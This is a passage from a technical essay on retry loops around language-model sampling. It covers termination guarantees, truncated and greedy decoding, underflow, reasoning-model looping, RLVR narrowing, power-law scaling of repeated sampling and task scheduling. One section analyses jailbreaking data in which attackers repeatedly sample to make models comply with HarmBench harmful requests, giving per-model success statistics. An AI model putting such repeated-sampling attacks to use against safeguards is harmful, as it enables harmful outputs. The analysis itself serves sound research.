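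Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, do a similar conversion for passages of books. A probability as low as 10^−21 can be enough to indicate that the model memorised a passage. At that probability, a 95% chance of seeing the passage takes 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would last nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second. They conclude that the number of tries is what matters, and that whether a model could ever produce a string "was never the right question".

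### What the guarantee rules out

If each attempt halts, a loop that draws a fresh sample from the full distribution each time terminates almost surely if and only if the checker accepts at least one string within the length limit. A proof of termination therefore rules out a test suite with contradictory tests, a length limit too short for any correct answer, and a false statement submitted to a sound proof checker. It must also rule out a deadlock, in which the scaffold and the checker wait for each other.

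A loop with any of these faults would run until someone stopped it. An engineer can often rule them out by writing one acceptable answer by hand and running the checker on it. This is harder in theorem proving, where the engineer can't know that the loop stops without already knowing that the statement has a short enough proof. In either case, the engineer learns about the task, the checker and the length limit, but not about the model.

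### Many accepted answers

A better reply to the table's last row is that p is the total probability of all accepted strings, which may be very numerous. Suppose the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 200 positions. It can produce 2^200 strings, each with probability 6 × 10^−61. If a tenth of them pass, p is 0.1 and the loop needs ten attempts on average.

Programs and proofs allow such variation in names, comments, the order of steps and any reasoning before the answer. The same text can also come from different token sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that softmax models give some probability, typically small, to every non-standard tokenization of a text. If a checker that reads only the text accepts one of these token sequences, it accepts them all.

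Wu and colleagues measured how well a small model predicted solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote to questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. On questions that the small model had solved at least once in 8,192 attempts but a further-trained version had not, the small model gave the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's solutions a geometric mean probability of about 0.81. At that rate, a particular 5,000-token solution has probability 10^−467. The small model still solved these questions by finding other solutions.

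Repeated sampling also works on practical programming tasks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite with one sample per issue and 56% with 250. These results show empirically that p is often large enough to be useful. Softmax positivity alone doesn't guarantee this, because it would hold even if every p were 10^−1000.

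### What to state instead

A claim about a loop becomes informative once it includes a number. The most useful number is a lower bound on p, such as "p is at least 0.05 on this task". A quantile of T, such as "99% of runs stop within 90 attempts", also works, as does the expected number of attempts. If attempts are independent and p is constant, either of these also implies a lower bound on p. If attempts influence each other, a uniform lower bound on p is the strongest of the three, because it bounds both the quantiles and the mean. A finite mean m still implies that at most 1% of runs need more than 100m attempts. With only a 99% quantile, the remaining 1% of runs might never stop.

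Failures alone can't give a positive lower bound on p, because they never rule out p = 0. Wu and colleagues give 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as the 95% upper confidence bound on p after n independent failures. For 8,192 failures, that bound is about 3.7 × 10^−4. But if 10 of 100 attempts pass, p is at least 5.5% with 95% confidence, and a loop with p = 5.5% has a 99% chance of stopping within 82 attempts.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks in a set for which p is at least τ. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, their base model reached p ≥ 0.2 on 14.9% of tasks and p ≥ 0.8 on 1.1%. After reinforcement learning with the KL-Cov method, the shares were 33.6% and 23.3%. The two models are equally good when judged by almost-sure termination, but a user who can make only two attempts per task would find them very different.

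Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use a quantile to define "extractable memorization": a model must reproduce the passage within a stated number of queries with a stated probability. They find evidence that Llama 3.1 70B memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book is extractable word for word with 95% probability in 100,000 queries. Allowing the output to differ from the original by up to five tokens raises the figure to at least 18.7%, since more strings then count as a success.

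For very short outputs, software can calculate a lower bound on the chance of success without sampling. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a Markov chain from the most likely tokens at each step and send the remaining probability to a dead end. Anything in the dead end counts as a failure, so the calculated chance of success is no higher than the true one. Each step loses fairly little probability, because the three most likely tokens hold over 90% of it on average in Google's Gemma models.

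In one test the models continued the opening words of *Lolita*, and success meant five tokens that closely matched the novel. The bound was 0.06 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.33 for the larger one, so 75 and 12 attempts, respectively, are enough for a 99% chance of success. The method doesn't extend to long answers. With up to 15 candidate tokens per step, even a five-token continuation by another model, Mistral-7B, required a chain of about 255,000 states, which took more than six hours to construct.

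### When small probabilities become zero

Softmax outputs are guaranteed to be positive only in exact arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so an exponential that is too small becomes exactly zero, which is called *underflow*. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, warn that softmax is prone to underflow, especially in low precision. Software commonly subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials, but *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) notes that this only keeps the exponentials from getting too large and does not prevent underflow.

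In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2^−149. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) derives that a softmax term therefore becomes zero if its logit is more than 149 ln 2, or about 103.28, below the largest. If every accepted string contains a token whose term is zero, the loop never stops, even though it would stop with probability one in exact arithmetic. For the 16-bit format float16, the same formula gives a cutoff of 16.6. *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that low-precision versions of GPT-2 rounded the probabilities of some words to zero until the researchers stored the probabilities in full precision.

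Underflow in 32-bit arithmetic has little practical effect on a retry loop. A token that underflows has a probability of about 10^−45 at most, so a loop that depended on it would need too many attempts to be practical. The limited precision of random numbers can exclude much more likely tokens. If a sampler chooses tokens by comparing a 24-bit random number with a running total of the probabilities, it can miss tokens whose probability is below 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8.

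The computed probability of a whole string can underflow to zero without affecting the sampler, which draws one token at a time and never multiplies the token probabilities together. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues consider 72 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000. Any such string has a computed probability of zero in 64-bit arithmetic, and they infer that some strings are impossible to generate. But the sampler still draws each token with probability 1/32,000, so every run produces a string whose computed probability is zero. A string is impossible only if one of its tokens has probability zero at the step where it would be drawn, which happens far more often when the sampler discards unlikely tokens on purpose.

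## Truncated and deterministic decoding: when the chance of success is exactly zero

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, but many samplers then discard the unlikely tokens, which is called *truncated decoding*. Truncation often improves long outputs, which would otherwise have many chances to pick up a bad token, but it removes the guarantee that a loop will eventually stop if the checker accepts at least one string. If every accepted answer contains a discarded token, the success probability p is exactly zero and more attempts can't help. Greedy decoding, stored responses and restrictive output formats can have the same effect.

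### What each rule removes

Each rule keeps some tokens, sets the probability of the others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one.

- *Greedy decoding* keeps only the most probable token.
- *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens.
- *Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking and keeps tokens until their total probability exceeds a threshold μ. (The p in its name is not the success probability.)
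- *Min-p*, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction b of the top token's.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of five tokens must fill in the missing comparison in `return 1/x if x __ 0 else 0`. The checker runs the code on a positive number, a negative number and zero. The code passes if it returns 1/x for the first two and 0 for zero, so only `!=` passes.

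| Token | Full distribution | Greedy | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, μ = 0.9 | Min-p, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>` | 0.60 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| `>=` | 0.25 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| `<` | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| `==` | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| `!=` | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the loop samples from the full distribution, it stops after 100 attempts on average. Under each of the four rules, p is 0, so P(T > n) = (1 − 0)^n = 1 for every n.

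A single discarded token also makes the probability of a longer answer zero, but p is zero only if every accepted answer contains a discarded token. A model that writes the whole line could avoid `!=` by writing `x < 0 or x > 0`, which would also pass.

Truncation sometimes discards tokens whose probability isn't negligible. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a sentence about rainbows at temperature 3, min-p discards "water", which has a probability of 3.4%, because "light" has 34.4%. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) found that when a document starts with "Donald", top-p can discard every next word except "Trump". The paper treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a smoothing distribution that keeps probabilities above zero, and truncation as an attempt to undo the smoothing. On this view, truncation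 should give zero probability only to words that nobody would write in that position, so discarding "Duck" after "Donald" is an error.

Rescaling can only raise the probabilities of the strings that truncation keeps. If a rule removes 1% of the probability at each step, it keeps 13% of the 200-token outputs sampled from the full distribution, and each becomes about 7.5 times as likely. Truncation can therefore raise p on most tasks while setting it to zero on a few.

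### Greedy calls, caches and fixed seeds

A greedy call computes a fixed function of the prompt. If the output fails and the scaffold sends the same prompt again, the model returns the same output and a deterministic checker rejects it again, so the loop either stops after the first attempt or never stops.

A greedy loop that adds each failure to the prompt can still make progress because the prompt changes. But the loop is deterministic, so for a given task it stops on every run or on none. If it has finitely many states, a run that doesn't stop eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats the same cycle forever.

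In practice, greedy calls on shared hardware don't always return identical outputs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A server that processes several users' requests together may add numbers in a different order from one call to the next. This changes the logits slightly, and the output changes if two leading tokens were almost tied.

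Such a change may free a stuck loop, but it doesn't guarantee a positive lower bound on p. In the table, the logit of `>` is 4.1 above that of `!=`, a gap much larger than normal rounding errors. Even when two logits are nearly tied, the outcome may depend on other users' traffic, for which the engineer has no probability distribution. A proof would have to treat that traffic as demonic choice and so assume the worst case, in which the loop repeats the same failure every time.

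Caches and fixed seeds can also make a random sampler repeat its output. A response cache stores the output for each prompt and returns it when the prompt is repeated. A fixed seed makes the random number generator produce the same numbers on every call, so on deterministic hardware the sampler draws the same tokens. In both cases the first output is random and later attempts copy it, so p₁ = p, every later p_n is 0, and the loop stops with probability p instead of 1. With p = 0.8, an engineer who assumes independent attempts expects 0.03% of runs to fail five times in a row, but 20% do.

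The fix is to bypass the cache on retries and use a new seed for each attempt. *Prompt caching* is harmless here because it stores the model's internal calculations for the prompt, and the model still samples a fresh output.

### A single call that never ends

Truncation can also discard the token that marks the end of the text, so a call without a length limit may never return. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) calls a decoding rule *incomplete* if it excludes at least one token at every step. Greedy decoding and top-k with k below the vocabulary size are incomplete, and top-p usually is.

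They prove that there is a model whose outputs end with probability one under full sampling but run forever with probability one under incomplete decoding. Their example is a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, with bounded internal values. These bounds keep the end token's probability above a fixed positive number at every step, so full sampling ends with probability one. But the network gives the end token a negative logit and every other token a positive one, so the end token always ranks last, and any rule that drops at least the lowest-ranked token drops it at every step.

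The theorem proves only that such a model exists. To test trained models, Welleck and colleagues gave them the first ten tokens of Wikipedia passages and measured the share of continuations that ran past a cutoff. With greedy decoding and a cutoff of 1,500 tokens, the share was 12.4% for a simple recurrent network and 1.5% for an LSTM, a more advanced recurrent network. It was 37.9% for GPT-2, a transformer, with a cutoff of 500. For the two recurrent networks, no continuations ran past the cutoff with full sampling, and about 0.1% did with top-p at μ = 0.2.

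An output that passes the cutoff may still end later, though. Welleck and colleagues also tested a version of top-p that always keeps the end token, which provably ends with probability one on these networks. With μ = 0.2, 0.04% of its outputs on the simple network still passed the cutoff, compared with 0.06% for ordinary top-p. Most of the outputs in that 0.06% could therefore have ended eventually.

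They also proposed a *self-terminating* model, in which the end token's probability rises towards one as the text grows. This reduced GPT-2's rate to zero but made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3. In *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) relaxed the design so that the end token's probability can rise or fall as long as it stays above a growing lower bound. Their version of GPT-2 predicted text as well as the ordinary one.

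The termination guarantee did little to keep continuations under 1,000 tokens. With greedy decoding, 23% of continuations from Choi and colleagues' model exceeded that length, compared with 27% for ordinary GPT-2. With top-p sampling at μ = 0.2, 73% of continuations from the original self-terminating design exceeded it, compared with 25% for ordinary GPT-2, even though only the self-terminating model is certain to finish.

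Most scaffolds can limit the output length. A call that reaches the limit halts, but its text is cut off, so the checker will usually reject it. If the sampler discards the end token on every attempt, every call runs to the limit and fails, and the loop retries forever.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, have made looping a relevant problem again. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) counts a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. On AIME problems with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training data, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest, so a greedy retry is most likely to repeat a loop on the problems where retries are most needed.

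Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits. One small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, looped on 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking looped on 4.7%. When a loop starts, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero. If every token in the loop has a probability above 0.95, top-p truncation with μ = 0.95 removes every alternative, so the model can't leave the loop. With a probability of 0.96 per token, sampling without truncation would draw a different token after 25 steps on average.

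### Output grammars

Some software restricts the output to a formal grammar, such as that of JSON. At each step it removes every token that can't lead to a valid string. This usually helps a retry loop, because it rules out strings that the checker would reject anyway. If the grammar permits every accepted answer, the restriction can't lower p, since rescaling the remaining tokens' probabilities can only raise the probabilities of the permitted strings.

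A grammar can exclude every right answer. For example, a field that accepts only whole numbers can't hold 2.5, and a list of five categories has no correct option for an item that belongs to none of them. Every output then has the correct form but fails the content check, so p is zero for any model at any temperature, and only changing the grammar can help.

The order of operations matters if the sampler also truncates. Suppose a grammar permits only `==` and `!=` in the earlier table. If the software applies the grammar before top-p, the probabilities of these tokens become 0.8 and 0.2. Top-p with μ = 0.9 keeps both, and the loop stops after five attempts on average. If the software applies top-p first, it keeps only `>`, `>=` and `<`. The grammar forbids all three, so no token remains.

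A grammar also affects which valid answer the loop returns. Suppose the model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Outputs that start with A are valid 1% of the time, and those that start with B are always valid. A plain retry loop that checks only the format returns an answer starting with B in 0.1/0.109, or 92%, of runs. With the grammar, every attempt passes, but only 10% of the answers start with B.

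### Does reinforcement learning put answers out of reach?

Training can also make a model less likely to produce some right answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts problems, software checks its answers, and training makes the successful outputs more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 samples. In another experiment, training raised the single-sample score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score with 256 samples.

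Wu and colleagues also found that more questions lost an observed success after training than gained one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes an explanation. Training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model samples one. With eight samples per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' controlled experiments, a problem with p = 0.01 yields no correct sample 92% of the time. Training on other problems can then make its correct solutions even rarer. The paper proposes a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, to give the model successes to learn from.

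The main objection is that, with hundreds of samples, a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that RLVR does better at every number of samples. This is a serious objection to the results in mathematics, but it doesn't explain why Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. They also read solutions to some of the hardest mathematics problems and found valid reasoning for most of the ones the base model had solved. The evidence for narrowing at these sample sizes is fairly good, at least for standard RLVR on the open models they tested.

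Under full sampling, p stays above zero because the trained model still uses softmax. But Yue and colleagues sampled with top-p at μ = 0.95, which can turn a small probability into a true zero. Suppose a base model starts a solution in one way with probability 0.90 and in another with probability 0.10. Top-p keeps both. If training changes these to 0.96 and 0.04, top-p discards the rarer start, which full sampling would still choose once in 25 attempts on average. Top-p may therefore account for some of the measured narrowing, but probably not most of it, because raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped only slightly.

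### Telling a zero from a small number

Failed attempts can't show whether p is zero or merely small. Yue and colleagues note that even uniform sampling of tokens would find a correct solution with astronomically many samples, but the truncated sampler in their experiments may never produce a given solution.

Proving that the chance of success is exactly zero requires inspecting the sampler. An engineer with a correct answer and access to the model's probabilities can run the model over that answer and check whether the sampler would keep each token. If it would discard any of them, that exact token sequence is impossible. A proof that p = 0 must rule out every accepted sequence, which is feasible when the accepted answers are five comparison operators but rarely when they are whole programs. The proof is easier for repeated greedy calls and faulty grammars because it doesn't require searching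 through possible answers.

The model-checking method of Gross and colleagues ignores unlikely tokens, so a result of zero applies only to the truncated process. For Gemma-7B, they calculated a probability of 0.0000 that a five-token continuation of "The player won because" would lean towards male terms. Even when the separate limit of 15 tokens has no effect, their settings let the calculation ignore up to 20% of the probability at each step. Over five steps, that can be as much as 67% in total, so the result is very weak evidence about full sampling.

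### Repairs

The most dependable repair is to use the full distribution for a small share λ of attempts. The success probability becomes

p = (1 − λ)·p_truncated + λ·p_full,

which is positive whenever p_full is. With λ = 0.1, the loop in the table has p = 0.001 and needs 1,000 attempts on average. On tasks where truncation works well, p falls by at most a tenth. A scaffold that makes five truncated attempts and then switches to full sampling for good needs only 105 attempts on average in the same example. It is better to mix whole attempts than single tokens: an answer with m discarded tokens picks up a factor of λ^m if the sampler chooses between the two distributions afresh at every token, but only one factor of λ if it chooses once per attempt.

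Varying the prompt changes the logits and therefore which tokens remain after truncation. If a greedy model succeeds on only one of ten phrasings, choosing a phrasing at random for each attempt gives p = 0.1, so the loop terminates almost surely. Trying the ten in order guarantees termination within ten attempts. If the model fails on all ten, both loops run forever, and the theory doesn't guarantee that any of the phrasings will work.

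If no truncation rule is active, raising the temperature above zero turns greedy decoding into full sampling and makes p positive again. With truncation, the effect depends on the rule. Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, so top-k with k = 2 discards `!=` at every temperature. If the software applies temperature before truncation, then for the same table, min-p with b = 0.05 keeps `!=` at temperature 2, and top-p with μ = 0.9 keeps it at temperature 4 but not at 3. Such high temperatures also make wrong tokens more likely in the rest of the answer. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it reduces looping without correcting the errors in what the model has learned. Duan and colleagues still saw numerical loops at temperature 1.

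A different model may rank the missing token higher. Pipis and colleagues took a response by OpenThinker3-1.5B, cut it off just before its final loop, and had QwQ-32B continue it with greedy decoding. The larger model avoided the loop and made substantial progress. The replacement doesn't have to be a stronger model. Yue and colleagues' results suggest trying an RLVR-trained model for the first few attempts, when it is more likely to succeed than its base model, and switching to the base model for tasks that remain unsolved after many failures.

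## Repeated sampling over many tasks: probability one with an infinite expected wait

A scaffold works on many tasks, and the probability p that an attempt succeeds differs from one task to the next. If attempts on each task are independent and share the same positive p, the retry loop stops with probability one on every task, after 1/p attempts on average. Each of these averages is finite, but their average over all the tasks can be infinite. In that case the loop terminates almost surely on a randomly chosen task, but its expected stopping time is infinite.

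### Average success and average attempts

Suppose that half of the tasks have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.1. The average success probability is 0.5, which seems to imply two attempts per task. But the expected stopping time is the average of 1/p, not one divided by the average of p:

E[T] = ½ · (1/0.9) + ½ · (1/0.1) = 5.6.

The hard tasks account for 90% of all attempts. After ten attempts per task, 17% of the tasks are still unsolved, compared with 0.1% if every task had p = 0.5. In general, E[1/p] is at least 1/E[p], with equality only if all tasks have the same p.

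Benchmark results show how large this effect can be. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems, counting an attempt as a success only if both answers were right. On average, the models solved 8.2% of the pairs with one attempt and 33.3% with the largest number tried (32 for one model and 128 for the others). If every model had an 8.2% chance on every pair, 32 attempts would have solved 94% of them. This comparison is rough because single attempts used different sampling settings from larger budgets, but the gap is probably too large for the settings to explain.

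The SWE-bench Lite results from Brown and colleagues have the same pattern. Their model solved 15.9% of issues with one sample and 56% with 250. If every issue had p = 0.159, 27 samples would have been enough to solve 99%.

### Exponential on each task, a power law on average

Much of the interest in this pattern goes back to the same 2024 paper. Brown and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of tasks that at least one sample solves, and found that it kept growing over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. They modelled coverage after k samples as

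coverage(k) ≈ exp(−a·k^−b),

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and benchmark. Once few tasks remain unsolved, −ln(coverage) is almost equal to the share of unsolved tasks, so the failure rate falls like k^−b. This is a *power law*, and it's much slower than the exponential decline (1 − p)^k that independent attempts produce on a single task.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained the difference using two datasets. The first came from Brown and colleagues, who had drawn 10,000 attempts from each of several Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The second came from a study of jailbreaking, in which an attacker repeatedly tries to get a model to comply with a harmful request. It covered 159 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, and an attempt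 counted as a pass if the attack worked. In both datasets, the failure rate declined exponentially on each task. Averaged across tasks, it declined as a power law for all but one of the models.

The average behaves differently because early attempts solve the easy tasks, leaving tasks with smaller and smaller values of p. After k attempts, the loop has probably solved the tasks with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below 1/k. The failure rate therefore depends on how many tasks have p below about 1/k.

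Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version. Suppose that for small p the density of p across tasks is close to C·p^(b−1), where b and C are positive. Then for large k,

average failure rate ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^−b,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. They also prove a converse: under mild regularity conditions, the failure rate can fall like k^−b only if the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. If b is below 1, this density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard tasks are common. If b is above 1, it shrinks to zero.

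A power law doesn't appear if every task has p above some fixed positive number. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues show that the average failure rate falls exponentially when p has a uniform distribution between two positive limits. This is the uniform floor applied across tasks instead of across histories. They use the same idea to explain why Llama 3 8B Instruct is the exception in the jailbreaking data. The attacks on it succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

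The fitted exponents for all the other models are well below 1. In the table, the last two columns are calculated from the fitted values of a and b:

| Model and benchmark | b | Share solved in 10,000 attempts, from the fit | Increase in attempts that halves a small failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, MATH | 0.194 | 26% | 36-fold |
| Pythia 12B, MATH | 0.370 | 87% | 6.5-fold |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, HarmBench | 0.256 | 55% | 15-fold |
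| GPT-4o mini, HarmBench | 0.492 | 96% | 4.1-fold |

On a single task with a success probability of p = 0.01 per attempt, every 69 further attempts halve the chance that the loop has still not succeeded. When the average failure rate over many tasks follows a power law in the number of attempts, halving it requires multiplying the number of attempts by a constant factor. If the power law fitted to Pythia 12B holds beyond the data, solving 99% of the problems would take about 11 million attempts per problem.

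### From the exponent to the expected wait

A program that picks a task at random and retries until it succeeds terminates almost surely if p is positive on every task, because the loop stops with probability one on whichever task the program picks. This holds even if p has no positive lower bound across the tasks.

The expected stopping time is the sum of P(T > k) over all k. If P(T > k) falls like k^−b, that sum is finite for b > 1 and infinite for b ≤ 1. When b ≤ 1, the program resembles the earlier countdown from a randomly drawn whole number, except that it draws a task instead of a number.

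The *Beta distribution* makes this easy to calculate. It is a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), so its exponent b is α. Schaeffer and colleagues derive

P(T > k) = Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + k)),

which is approximately Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · k^−α for large k. The expected stopping time is

E[T] = E[1/p] = (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) if α > 1,

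and it's infinite if α ≤ 1. The average of p is α/(α + β), so setting α = β always gives an average success probability of 0.5. But E[T] is 3 attempts for α = β = 2, 12 for 1.1, and 102 for 1.01. At α = β = 1, where p is uniform between 0 and 1, P(T > k) = 1/(k + 1). Half of the runs then stop at the first attempt and 99% within 99 attempts, while the mean is infinite.

The fitted exponents are lower still. With α = ½ and β = 1, a third of first attempts succeed and more than half of the runs stop within three attempts. About 8.8% of runs need more than 100 attempts and about 0.9% need more than 10,000, close to the figures for the random walk with a fair coin. Because the mean is infinite, the average number of attempts per task grows with the size of the workload. The longest 1% of runs take more than about 7,900 attempts, and the longest 0.01% take more than about 79 million. A workload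 of 10,000 tasks will often include a run of that length, which alone adds about 7,900 attempts to the average per task.

A limit on attempts makes their mean number finite but leaves some tasks unsolved. In this example, with a limit of 100, the average is 17 attempts per task and 8.8% of tasks remain unsolved. With a limit of 10,000, the average is 176 and 0.9% remain unsolved.

The conditional success probability also falls, although p is constant on each task. After k failures on a randomly chosen task, the next attempt succeeds with probability

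p_{k+1} = α/(α + β + k).

For α = ½ and β = 1, the chance of success is 33% on the first attempt and 0.5% on the next attempt after 100 failures. It falls because each failure makes it more likely that the task was hard from the start. A model that gets worse at a single task as its errors accumulate can produce the same averages, so an engineer needs repeated runs on the same task to distinguish the two explanations.

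### How good is the evidence for an infinite mean?

Taken literally, the fitted exponents imply an infinite expected wait for every model in the paper except Llama 3 8B Instruct. But this result depends on values of p that nobody has measured. With 10,000 attempts per problem, researchers can't distinguish p = 10^−6 from p = 10^−9. If the density is proportional to p^(−0.63), which matches b = 0.37, and no task has p below 10^−6, the mean is about 3,600 attempts. If the lower limit is 10^−9, the mean is about 275,000.

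If every p is positive, a benchmark of 128 problems has a finite mean, since the average of 128 finite numbers is finite. The claim of an infinite mean applies to the wider population of tasks from which the benchmark is drawn. For budgeting, it is safer to conclude that the mean depends mostly on the few hardest tasks, and that a trial on a modest number of tasks will tend to underestimate it.

Some of the fits are also weaker evidence than others. The theorem is about large k, when few tasks remain unsolved. According to its fitted curve, Pythia 70M leaves 74% of the problems unsolved after 10,000 attempts, so its exponent may not describe the eventual decline. The researchers who collected the jailbreaking data drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts, so the samples aren't quite independent. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as a minor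 correction, although they suspect it explains why their two ways of estimating b agree less closely on these data than on MATH.

They also suggest two reasons for the power laws that have little to do with language models. Benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to pay attention to a striking pattern. A company's workload may therefore have a different distribution. Still, exponents below 1 have appeared in coding as well as mathematics and jailbreaking. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) estimates exponents of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and 0.12 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite.

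### Tasks that never succeed

If some tasks have p = 0, perhaps because their tests contradict each other or the sampler discards a necessary token, the average failure rate can't fall to zero. Let s be the share of such tasks. Then

P(T > k) = s + (1 − s)·(average of (1 − p)^k over the other tasks),

which tends to s. The loop terminates with probability 1 − s, and E[T] is infinite whatever the other tasks are like. If 5% of tasks are impossible and the rest have p = 0.5, then 5.1% are unsolved after ten attempts, and further attempts make almost no difference.

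A permanent floor of this kind is hard to distinguish from a slow power law. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting coverage by fitting a smooth distribution to the observed success rates. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the coverage curve. But a smooth distribution gives every unsolved task a small positive p, so the method assumes that no tasks are impossible. For Pythia 12B, the fitted power law predicts that the unsolved share will fall from about 13% at 10,000 attempts to 2.4% at a million. If the unsolved problems are impossible for the model, the share will stay near 13%.

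Recent agents also fail persistently on particular tasks. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four models on 50 tasks in simulated banks, such as reconciling records, obtaining approval and making payments. Each model attempted each task eight times, and a full pass required meeting every grading requirement. On the 25 tasks with a single instruction, the number that a model never fully passed was 6 for Gemini 4 Argon, 8 for Claude Opus 5.5, 5 for Grok 4.7 and 5 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The other 25 tasks involved a conversation with a simulated bank employee:

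| Model | Full passes, share of attempts | Tasks never passed, out of 25 | Expected number if p were the same on every task | Estimated standard deviation of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 0.7 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published results. The standard deviation is based on the share of pairs of attempts in which both passed. If attempts are independent, this share estimates the average of p², and subtracting the square of the average pass rate gives the variance of p between tasks.

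Sol had a higher pass rate than Grok on a single attempt but solved far fewer tasks within eight attempts, 14 compared with 22. Sol's results were much closer to all or nothing. It passed five tasks on all eight attempts, while Grok passed none on all eight. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded part of the work, but Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts and agreed on 98.6% of the outcomes. On these figures, an engineer who can make only one attempt would slightly prefer Sol, and one who can easily retry would prefer Grok. With only 25 tasks tested, either preference might not hold for other banking work.

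Eight failures are weak evidence that a task is impossible, since they are compatible with any p up to 31% at 95% confidence. The strongest candidate for an impossible task is SQ-10, on which all 32 attempts by the four models received no credit. Even there, the average of the four models' success probabilities could be as high as 8.9%. All 32 attempts failed the same check, on how much money was available to pay suppliers. In the attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent read the amount already borrowed but left it out of the calculation. Another task had one full pass in 32 attempts, and nearly all the failures lost the same fact from a review note. Such repeated errors suggest that p is low because of a specific misunderstanding, which a better prompt might fix sooner than more attempts would.

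### Trying every task before retrying any

With many tasks waiting, a scaffold can choose which one to attempt next. The obvious method is to retry one task until it succeeds and then move to the next. Meir and colleagues call this *solve-to-completion* and propose an alternative, *Reset-and-Discard* (ReD). ReD attempts the first task in a queue once, then removes the task if the attempt succeeds or moves it to the back if it fails. It discards only solved tasks.

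If half of 1,000 tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, solve-to-completion needs an average of 5.6 attempts per task, so 1,000 attempts solve about 180 tasks. With the same 1,000 attempts, ReD tries every task once and solves about 500. ReD's first round therefore averages two attempts per solved task, although two was the wrong figure for the expected wait on a random task.

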